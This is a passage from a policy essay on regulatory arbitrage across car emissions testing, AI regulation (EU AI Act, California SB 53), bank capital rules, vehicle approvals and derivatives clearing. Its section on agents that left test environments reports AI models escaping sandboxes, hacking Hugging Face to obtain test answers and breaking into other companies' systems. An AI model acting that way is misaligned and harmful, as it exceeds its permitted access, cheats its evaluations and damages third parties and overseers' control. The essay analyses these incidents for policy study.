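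The Commission gave the carmakers most of what they wanted. On 28 November, one day before the deadline, it proposed to freeze the factor until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the Commission as saying that the freeze offers carmakers "temporary short-term flexibility" and encourages longer range. The freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November, and the Commission plans to update the factor regularly from 2030, based on real driving. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the vote in the committee of national representatives that handles vehicle rules.

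There is a reasonable case for giving carmakers time, since they plan models years ahead. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) notes that they also face competition from Chinese producers while investing in new electrified platforms. But the environmental case for this freeze is weak, because the Commission would again be rewarding range, which has grown for years without reducing emissions on the road.

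The proposal also creates a new threshold at a range of 80 km. A car with a range of 79 km would get the stricter factor and a car with 80 km the lenient one. If the factors at that range are close to those for the 70 km car, the extra kilometre would lower the official figure by roughly 30 g/km. Carmakers will probably build many cars with a range just above 80 km.

### Volkswagen's software

The best-known emissions scandal, Dieselgate, involved a different pollutant and a different kind of conduct. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained software that detected laboratory tests. It switched the emissions controls on during a test and off on the road.

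This was fraud within one definition and didn't depend on a difference between two countries' rules. EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making false statements about imported goods. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, plus billions more for other remedies. By early 2019, no EU member state had penalised a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, though some had imposed fines under consumer or commercial law.

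The remedies also differed. American authorities required Volkswagen to bring its diesels below the NOx limit or scrap them. In Europe, most recalled cars got a software update. When motoring clubs tested nine of the updated cars on a motorway cycle, NOx had fallen by 25%, to an average of 590 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km). The European laboratory limit for these diesels was 180 or 80 mg/km, depending on the car's age. Volkswagen gained from weaker enforcement in Europe, even though the same conduct was illegal on both continents.

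Other carmakers' conduct is harder to classify. After the scandal, several governments retested diesels and found that almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. Many models reduced their emissions controls in ordinary conditions, such as mild weather. The law allowed this in limited cases, including to protect the engine, and carmakers relied on that exception. In a dispute that fits the word "avoision" well, German officials alleged that some Fiat cars switched their controls off after 22 minutes, two minutes after the official test would have ended. Italy's transport ministry replied that the cars only adjusted them.

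The EU added a test on public roads to deal with NOx. Carmakers attach portable measuring equipment to a car and drive it in traffic, so software that detects a laboratory test is of little use. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car met the new road limit of 168 mg/km, whereas earlier generations had averaged about 450 and 800 mg/km. The Commission had first proposed a limit of 128 mg/km. The test excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warned that carmakers might optimise their cars for the conditions it covers.

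### How much was gaming, and who paid

Lawful use of test tolerances probably explains a large part of the old CO2 gap. In 2016, new cars emitted 47 g/km more on the road than in the official test. That year, the Dutch research institute TNO reported that official values averaged 20 g/km lower than those from independent tests. If that difference applied to all new cars, about two fifths of the gap came from how carmakers prepared and ran the test. The rest would come from differences between the laboratory and ordinary driving.

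This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different studies. It may also be too low, because a carmaker can tune an engine to do well at the particular speeds in the test, and an independent laboratory that follows the same schedule won't detect that. The gap grew from 12 g/km in 2001 to 47 g/km in 2016, which suggests that the test's basic lack of realism wasn't the only cause. Gaming is a likely explanation, though changes in cars and driving habits could also have contributed.

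Buyers paid part of the cost when they bought fuel. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that owners of plug-in hybrids spend over €500 a year more than the official figures imply. Some may have got money back through lower car prices, if carmakers passed on their savings, or through taxes that favour cars with low official emissions.

Everyone else bears the cost of the extra CO2. The ICCT's researchers found an average gap of 99 g/km for plug-in hybrids and assumed that each car would travel 240,000 km in its lifetime. For the roughly 840,000 that Europeans register each year, that comes to

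99 g/km × 240,000 km × 840,000 ≈ 20 million tonnes

For cars registered from 2021 to 2025, the EU has counted towards its targets about 100 million tonnes of emissions reductions that won't happen.

### Choosing an approval authority

Before the 2018 reform, a carmaker could have a car certified by any of 28 national authorities and then sell it throughout the EU. It could also get the emissions certificate in one country and the whole-vehicle certificate in another. The authorities and technical services earned fees from this work, which gave them a reason to keep carmakers happy.

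T&E's *Type Approval Authorities’ EMIS hearings* (2016) argues that carmakers shopped around for approval authorities. BMW got emissions approval for some of its most polluting models in Ireland but had the whole vehicles certified in Germany. Mazda got emissions approval in Luxembourg and whole-vehicle approval in Britain. Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities of its own and could review 3.5 test reports an hour. UTAC, France's only technical service, told the European Parliament's inquiry that it would have no customers left if it checked what cars did on the road.

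These examples show that carmakers could shop for a lenient authority and that a testing body feared they would, but they don't show that carmakers chose an authority because it was lenient, or that the choice made their cars dirtier. Opel got emissions approval for its Zafira in Germany, its home country, and the car still had suspiciously high emissions. Italy's ministry defended Fiat, a domestic company. Governments that protect their own carmakers would enforce the rules weakly even if no carmaker shopped around. A better test would compare the road emissions of similar cars that different authorities had approved.

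Splitting approval between authorities made enforcement harder. Germany had approved the Zafira's emissions, but only the Dutch authority, which had certified the whole vehicle, could order a recall. Dutch officials considered it Germany's job to tell them about a problem, and neither side acted.

The 2018 reform kept the national authorities but gave the Commission power over their work. The Commission can now review how they certify cars, test vehicles itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, and order recalls. It can also fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already done so. National authorities must test cars already on the road, and a separate regulation requires them to use such tests to check official CO2 values, as the European Commission explains.

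The required number of checks is small. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 it registers in a year, with a minimum of five, and a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The Netherlands registered about 455,000 light vehicles in 2016, which would require 11 tests, three of them for emissions. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year. American regulators also let carmakers run their own certification tests, but repeat 15% of them, choosing some at random and others according to risk.

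AI developers in Illinois may similarly be able to shop for lenient auditors once the state's audit requirement begins in 2028. An auditor with a reputation for strictness could lose clients, as UTAC expected to.

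## Observed AI developers: what they have done so far

The record for frontier AI developers is short and consists mostly of announcements, complaints and official inquiries, whereas researchers who studied banks and carmakers had years of loan records, repo contracts and fuel-meter readings. Developers have kept products out of Europe, refused to sign a voluntary code and argued about what a rule covers. There is no documented case so far of a developer redesigning a model, or changing how it counts compute, to stay below a legal threshold.

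### Products that reached Europe late

Several American companies have launched AI products in the EU months after launching them at home, or have withheld them altogether.

| Product | First launch | In the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's assistant Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
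| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | Data protection |

Before Bard's launch, Ireland's data protection regulator said Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. In June 2024 the same regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta then postponed its assistant, saying it could offer only a second-rate product without local data. The privacy group noyb replied that Meta could have asked its users for consent and had chosen not to.

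Apple blamed the delay of its AI features on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, and said that complying could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the delay as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

The AI Act doesn't explain any of these delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and developers had a reason to release earlier, because models already on the EU market by then got two more years to comply. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so either the extra time wasn't worth rushing for or the model wasn't ready. No developer appears to have publicly blamed the 10^25 threshold for a delay.

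Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models comes closer to arbitrage. It excludes people living in the EU and companies based there, except as users of a finished product that contains one of the models. An American company could therefore build a chatbot on the model and offer it to Europeans. Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation and complained specifically about training on European data. Whatever the motive, the licence stopped European developers from using the model, but its abilities could still reach Europe. The company selling the chatbot would take on the provider's duties, although it would know far less than Meta about how the model was trained.

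### Meta, xAI and the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

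The Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. But refusing to sign lets a developer propose its own definitions for many details that the Act leaves open and the Code fills in, including the four risks signatories must always assess and the deadlines for reporting incidents. Whether Meta has done so isn't public. Its reasons for refusing may simply be the ones Kaplan gave, and more than 40 large European companies asked for a pause in applying the Act that same month.

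xAI's choice doesn't look like an attempt to avoid risk rules, since it accepted the chapter that contains them. Its objection was mainly to the copyright rules, which have little to do with how a regulator measures danger.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, identifies them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased system. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered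 three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it believed were part of the test.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

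The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic because they happened during testing. The reports don't attribute this argument to either company. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run.

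Both positions can be right about a model that the developer eventually sells. The developer may be free to experiment before the sale, and the Commission can ask afterwards how it assessed the risks during training. The question is harder for a model that stays in the laboratory. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU when it attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly describe the test as pre-release. It could do so much more easily for the other system involved. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that this system, an "internal-only research model", had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

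Neither company seems to have labeled product work as research to escape the Act, as Yew and colleagues had warned firms might. Developers ought to test dangerous models before release, and nothing suggests that either company chose the word "testing" with the Act in mind. But if the exemption holds, a developer will have a reason to leave a model in "testing" longer, even when its mistakes can reach other companies' computers.

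The incidents also show that a developer's duty to report depends on the jurisdiction. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU Act, but that future incidents may not be. The breach probably wasn't reportable in California, because most parts of the state's definition require that somebody be hurt. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

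### Models kept for internal use

Developers often use a model themselves before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The commentary also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

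An internal model can be more dangerous than its public version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers and may let the model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and outside researchers never see the internal version, so they can't report problems with it.

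California and the EU approach such models differently.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duties begin | When the developer places the model on the EU market, which may include some internal uses | When the developer trains the model, released or not |
| Main duty on internal use | The same as for a released model, if the Act applies | Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
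| What officials receive | Mainly the developer's general safety framework, until the model is on the market | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every quarter |
| What is unclear | Where research ends and internal use begins | What counts as using a model "extensively" |

The EU's position depends on the meaning of "placing on the market". On a narrow reading, a developer that never offers a model to anyone else has not placed it on the market. Pistillo argues for a wider reading in three steps. First, an internal model needs tools, such as access to the company's code, to do useful work, and a model combined with tools is an AI system. Second, a company that starts using such a system itself has put it into service. Third, according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start), a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts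 that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

It would also be odd for the Act to exclude internal general-purpose models, because it could then cover a company's internal use of a weaker, specialised system but not that company's internal use of the most capable models.

There are good objections, and Pistillo accepts that the question is open. Under the same recital, the duties shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as they don't affect people's rights. Pistillo would limit the Act's separate exemption for scientific research to work not aimed at a product, such as studying how a small model computes, so it wouldn't cover making the company's chips faster. But the line is blurry, because a discovery about how models learn may later be used in a product.

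Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to write code and design experiments for its successors. California's duty on internal use applies if the developer is large. In the EU, the developer could call the work research, and the Commission could reply that designing the next product is essential to selling it. The developer could also argue that it never put the system into service in the EU, because only its engineers in San Francisco used it. That argument would be weaker if its staff in Paris used the results.

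Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a model in-house, such as needing time to test it or lacking the chips to serve customers. No public evidence shows that any developer has done so to avoid European law. California's coverage is wider, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials there receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

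SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, and a dispute over what one framework meant began within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that reaching this threshold should also have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

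OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

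The critics thought one condition was enough, while OpenAI thought the framework required two. A model is less likely to be covered under OpenAI's reading, since missing either condition exempts it. That reading also depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI couldn't measure well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the company lacked robust tests for it and had to rely on substitutes.

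The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of release, before the complaint, so it didn't invent the argument in response. It had also been monitoring its own use of such models for five months, and took the results as a sign that this one was unlikely to misbehave. But it admitted that the monitoring worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

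OpenAI also treated the two uncertain metrics differently. It wasn't sure that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but assumed it had as a precaution. It wasn't sure about autonomy either, but treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. US government testers had watched the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI understands it, but it makes the decision on autonomy harder to defend than the one on cybersecurity.

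A second dispute followed the Hugging Face breach, over whether the models had reached the higher "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the threshold, but he conceded that the wording left room for dispute because the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

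In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach, was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have been changing the rules because a model was approaching the limit. The framework could also have needed revision because it was written before such models existed, and OpenAI did volunteer that Astra might be over the line. The wording of the new threshold will be better evidence of the company's reasons than the timing.

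OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also differs from California in how it defines serious harm. Harm is "severe" under the framework only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 500 people could meet California's definition of a catastrophe without meeting the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI adds that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

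### Thresholds for AI that speeds up research

Some developers' frameworks also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Pistillo explains that a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't, but thought it plausible that models with very effective supporting software might be close to doing so.

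Other thresholds depend on the pace of progress. Pistillo quotes one based on whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves the developer to decide which historical rate to use.

Suppose a developer's models improved by 10 points in one year, 16 in the next, when AI was already helping, and 20 in the third. Progress in the third year was twice as fast as in the first, but only 1.25 times as fast as in the second. If the threshold were a doubling, the developer would reach it using the first year as the baseline but stay well below it using the second. Outsiders would find the choice hard to check because most of the evidence comes from work inside the company.

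### What would count as proof

Proof of arbitrage would have to show that a developer behaved differently because of the rule. Economists often look for this with a bunching test. For training compute, they would take these steps:

1. Sort models by the compute used to train them, in bands that each cover the same multiple, such as a doubling.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the legal threshold, to estimate how many models would be near it if the law didn't exist.
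3. Compare that estimate with the actual number just below the threshold.

Excess = models observed just below − models expected just below

An excess of models below the threshold and a matching gap above it would suggest that developers had moved models, or at least their reported figures, from above the threshold to below it.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for training compute, and at present it would be weak because there are too few models. Suppose researchers find eight models between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, and that without the law each would be equally likely to fall on either side of 10^26. Chance alone would put at least six of the eight below 10^26 about 14% of the time. With 80 models, the probability of at least 60 falling below it by chance would be less than one in 100,000. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted only a little over 30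 models above 10^25 operations, spread over a wide range.

Most leading developers also no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. Errors of that size would make a cluster of models just below the threshold harder to detect, and could hide it completely.

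A good test would also compare periods with and without the rule. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, Trump revoked it in January 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. No American law in force used the figure between January and September. If developers respond to the threshold, models planned in those months should cluster less than models planned before or after. But very few models would qualify, and developers may have expected the state laws.

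Even a clear fall in compute would have possible explanations other than regulation. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was getting better returns from improving a model after pre-training than from a larger pre-training run. A company trying to save money would make the same choice as one trying to avoid a threshold. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would want to know whether developers with more to lose from regulation cut their compute more, as the banks with weaker leverage ratios cut their repos more.

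Internal records would be stronger evidence than any statistical pattern. They might show that a developer planned to stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 for legal reasons, or that it prepared different compute totals for the same model for the EU and California. An employee might reveal such records, or an official might request them. Developers normally notify the Commission only about models that exceed 10^25, so it doesn't hear about those just below the threshold, which matter most for a bunching test. But providers of smaller general-purpose models usually have to record their training compute, and the AI Office can request those records. The AI Office could therefore run a better test than any outsider, though it would still have few models to work with.

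## Case histories: common standards and mutual recognition in banking, derivatives and vehicles

Governments were trying to close gaps between national definitions long before AI. Some adopted a common rule (convergence), while others kept their own rules and accepted each other's results (mutual recognition). The records in banking, vehicles, derivatives and accounting are long enough to show who checked these arrangements, what went wrong and why some lasted.

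### Basel: a common minimum without legal force

The Basel Committee's members agree on minimum capital rules for international banks, and each member then writes them into its own law. The Basel Committee (2025) says its decisions have "no legal force", so a member that omits part of the rules breaks a commitment but not a treaty.

Members of the Basel Committee have reviewed each other's rules since 2012. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year. The jurisdiction under review first compares its own regulations with the Basel text. Experts from other members' authorities then go through the comparison line by line, with two people covering each area, and list the deviations. If a deviation can be quantified, they calculate how much it changes banks' reported ratios, using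 data from a sample of banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. A separate team checks the draft report before the Committee approves it. The jurisdiction can comment but has no part in the decision.

The experts grade each component of the rules and then the whole, on a scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Stricter rules in one area can't make up for weaker ones in another, and the overall grade should normally be at most one step above the lowest component grade. A jurisdiction with seven compliant components and one non-compliant one would normally get the second-lowest grade.

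In December 2014, the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant", a grade that has since been renamed. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) rated eight of the EU's 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The last was non-compliant because the EU had exempted derivatives trades with many non-financial companies, among others, from a Basel III capital requirement. The requirement covers the risk that a derivative will lose value to a bank because the other party has become more likely to default. The United States was graded "largely compliant" on the same day, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee*.

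An earlier, preliminary review, covered in Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*, had already found the EU's rules materially non-compliant in two respects. The European Commission replied to the 2014 grade in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014). It welcomed the programme but stressed that the EU applied one rulebook to all 8,000 of its banks, although the standards were designed for large international ones. That is a fair point about the EU's ambition, but covering small banks doesn't reduce the advantage that large ones get from an exemption.

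*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, urged the European Central Bank to act first and legislators to follow. But when the EU rewrote its capital rules in 2024, it kept the derivatives exemption, its worst deviation, despite ten years of a poor grade. Peer review seems to work better on deviations that no government badly wants to keep. By 2014, many of the jurisdictions under review had already amended their rules. Changes finalised before a cut-off date count towards a government's grade, so it has a reason to fix problems during the review.

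In October 2025 the Committee renamed the second-lowest grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer, since the old name can sound worse than "non-compliant". The word "partially" understates the problem, because the grade means that a jurisdiction's deviations have a significant impact on financial stability or fair competition. But the new handbook is stricter about delay. A member that hasn't published final rules for every component of the revised risk-weighting standards by 1 January 2028 will be listed as non-compliant until it does.

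The reviewers compare regulations and don't check how banks apply them. The German banks whose risk estimates fell once capital requirements depended on them could have been following rules that reviewers would rate fully compliant. Peer review is better suited to problems like window dressing, because reviewers can check whether a country's rules require banks to disclose daily averages.

The Basel standards have probably lasted partly because they require little of governments that disagree with them. The EU, for example, could accept a poor compliance grade, keep its exemption and remain a member in good standing.

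### Vehicles: accepting approvals or only sharing rules

The United Nations' 1958 agreement on vehicles goes further. A country that applies a regulation under the agreement has to accept approvals from any other country that applies the same regulation. Under the revised text (United Nations, 2016), the country can't require further testing or documents before the approved product goes on sale.

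Member countries choose which UN regulations to apply. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide by the international carmakers' association OICA, explains that a member may apply none of them, or may keep its own national rules as an alternative if it also accepts UN approvals.

The agreement has safeguards against bad approvals. Suppose Italy approves a headlamp and Japan, which applies the same regulation, later finds that the lamps on sale are too bright. Japan can ask for the information Italy based its decision on. Italy has to make sure the manufacturer corrects the fault and keep the other countries informed, and Japan can ban sales in the meantime. If the manufacturer hasn't fixed the lamp within three months, or six with an extension, Italy must withdraw the approval. Japan can also stop applying the whole regulation with a year's notice.

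Only Italy can withdraw the approval, which is the weak point. If Italian officials are slow or want to protect a domestic firm, Japan can block the lamp only in its own market. Choosing a lenient approval authority, as carmakers allegedly did within the EU, could therefore work under the UN agreement too.

Mutual recognition can also hold back a country that improves its test. Some countries had put the WLTP, the newer laboratory test, into national law but still applied the older UN regulations on emissions and fuel consumption, so they had to accept approvals under those regulations as an alternative to the new test. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to let these countries refuse such approvals. OICA wanted the right of refusal to end once the WLTP itself became a UN regulation.

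The United States never joined the 1958 agreement. Its road-safety agency, NHTSA, explained in the Federal Register (2000) that it had not been feasible to develop American safety rules in what was then mainly a European forum, and that its enforcement procedures were incompatible with an obligation to accept other countries' approvals. Europe still has considerable influence there, because new regulations need four fifths of the votes cast and the EU can cast one for each of its 27 member states.

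Carmakers disagree about whether the United States could join the agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks them afterwards. The German carmakers' association, VDA, considers this system incompatible with the agreement, while OICA thinks a country with self-certification could join if it accepted approval certificates as proof of compliance. OICA has the better reading of the text, which explicitly mentions self-certification. But an agency that relies on its own checks would find it difficult to accept a foreign certificate as proof.

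The United States instead helped negotiate a parallel agreement, also hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and in June 1998 became the first country to sign it. Under the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (UNECE, 1998), members write technical regulations together and adopt them by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process and try to decide quickly. It can still reject the regulation or adopt something stricter, and it doesn't have to accept other members' approvals.

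Even this worried American consumer groups, who feared that decisions made in Geneva would decide the outcome of rule-making at home. NHTSA replied that it could not change a safety standard without following American law.

### One emissions test in several versions

The WLTP came out of the 1998 agreement. Work followed a roadmap, presented in August 2009, that set 2014 as the target, according to a draft standard from India's road transport ministry, MoRTH. Countries adopted the test first as a global technical regulation and later as a regulation under the 1958 agreement (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443*, 2023). The second step should have allowed a car tested in one country to be sold in all the others.

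However, the countries had not agreed on which speeds to test. The full test has four phases, at low, medium, high and extra-high speed. The EU uses all four, while Japan leaves out the fastest because it doesn't match Japanese driving. Suppose a car emits 120 g/km over the first three phases, which cover about 15 km, and 150 g/km over the last 8.25 km. Its average would be 120 g/km in Japan and about 131 g/km in the EU.

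Three phases: 120 g/km

Four phases: (15 × 120 + 8.25 × 150) ÷ 23.25 ≈ 131 g/km

Both results come from the same procedure and equipment. If the two regions had to accept each other's figures, a carmaker could test this car over three phases and lower its reported figure in Europe by 11 g/km.

The UN regulation prevents this by limiting what countries have to recognise. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 111/00* (2024), which reproduces much of the UN text, explains that Level 1A has four phases and Level 1B has three, with different emission limits. Other countries do not have to recognise approvals under either level. A later version combines the most stringent procedures and limits, and every country that applies the regulation has to accept approvals under that version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R154* records that 37 countries voted for it and none against.

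A carmaker can therefore pay for one demanding test that is valid everywhere or test separately for each region, but it can't use the most lenient result abroad. The drawback is that a company selling only in lenient countries gains nothing from the common version, so there is little pressure to drop the regional ones. An October 2025 draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2025), still included all three versions.

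Countries can also combine parts of the regional standards. Australia's new rule, which began to apply to new models in December 2025, lets carmakers use the three-phase procedure if the car meets the emission limits of the four-phase level. That makes it easier to import cars tested for Japan, but the combination doesn't quite match either region's standard.

### Derivatives: comparing outcomes instead of texts

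After the 2008 crisis, the main economies agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and pays one if the other defaults. Each trader has to deposit money, called margin, to cover possible losses.

A derivatives trade between a New York bank and a Paris bank could fall under both American and European law. In July 2013 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued guidance on "substituted compliance", under which a foreign dealer can follow its home country's rules in place of American ones. That December, the CFTC approved this for parts of the rules of six jurisdictions, including the EU and Japan. Under the EU's version, called equivalence, the European Commission assesses a country's regime, and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, then decides whether to recognise each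 clearing house.

Under both systems, officials compare the outcomes of the rules, so the wording can differ. They ask whether the foreign rules achieve the same objective, such as protecting a clearing house against the default of a large member, and whether the foreign regulator can enforce them. This makes recognition possible between different legal systems, but officials have to decide how similar the outcomes must be.

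EU and American margin rules for futures and other exchange-traded contracts were hard to compare. EU rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, while American rules required enough for one. But the EU r 
ules did not necessarily require more margin overall, because they allowed the positions of a clearing member's clients to offset one another (net), while American clearing houses calculated margin for each client separately (gross).

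Suppose covering one day of price movements requires $10,000 per contract. The typical price movement grows with the square root of time, so it is about 1.41 times as large over two days, and the two-day requirement is about $14,100.

| Clients' positions | US: one day, gross | EU: two days, net |
|---|---|---|
| One has bought 100 contracts, the other has sold 60 | $1.6 million | $0.56 million |
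| One has bought 100 contracts, the other has bought 60 | $1.6 million | $2.26 million |

The American method collects almost three times as much when the clients take opposite sides, and about 30% less when they take the same side. Neither definition is always stricter, so each regulator could sincerely believe that its own was safer.

In July 2013 the European Commission and the CFTC announced a plan to resolve their cross-border differences. In October 2014 the Commission recognised the clearing-house regimes of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore, but not that of the United States. Without recognition, European banks would have needed much more capital for their business with American clearing houses, and the EU repeatedly postponed the deadline. The Commission and the CFTC reached a deal on 10 February 2016, and both adopted the necessary decisions in mid-March.

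The regulators agreed that American clearing houses seeking recognition had to use the two-day standard for members' own positions, where there are no client positions to offset against each other, but could keep one-day gross margin for clients. Agricultural contracts traded and cleared in the United States were exempt. The deal was sensible because it applied the European standard where the American one was clearly lower. But comparing this one quantity took more than two and a half years, even though the regulators wanted to agree.

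American banks found a gap in the CFTC's guidance, which applied many of the agency's rules to a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's trades. Banks removed the guarantees from many trades booked through their London affiliates. This took the trades outside those rules, though the same traders could go on making them for the same group.

The change had some real effect, because a client without a guarantee has no legal claim on the parent if the affiliate fails. But a parent may rescue an affiliate anyway to protect its reputation. In December 2007, Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets onto its own balance sheet from investment funds it had sponsored, though it had no legal obligation to do so. If clients and managers expect a rescue, the risk remains in the United States even though American rules no longer cover the trade.

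The CFTC closed part of the gap in 2016. It applied its margin rules for trades that don't go through a clearing house to any foreign subsidiary included in an American parent's consolidated accounts, whether or not the parent guarantees the subsidiary. A test based on consolidated accounts is harder to avoid because a bank would have to give up control of the subsidiary. The CFTC's broader cross-border rule of 2020 still relied on guarantees. It added a category for risky subsidiaries without guarantees, but excluded those in banking groups that the Federal Reserve supervises.

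### Accounting: recognition without a common number

Accounting is better documented than the 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU on product testing, but it fits the pattern less well. Foreign companies that listed shares in the United States once had to recalculate their profits and equity under American accounting standards and explain the differences. For 1993, for example, Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of more than 1.8 billion marks under American ones.

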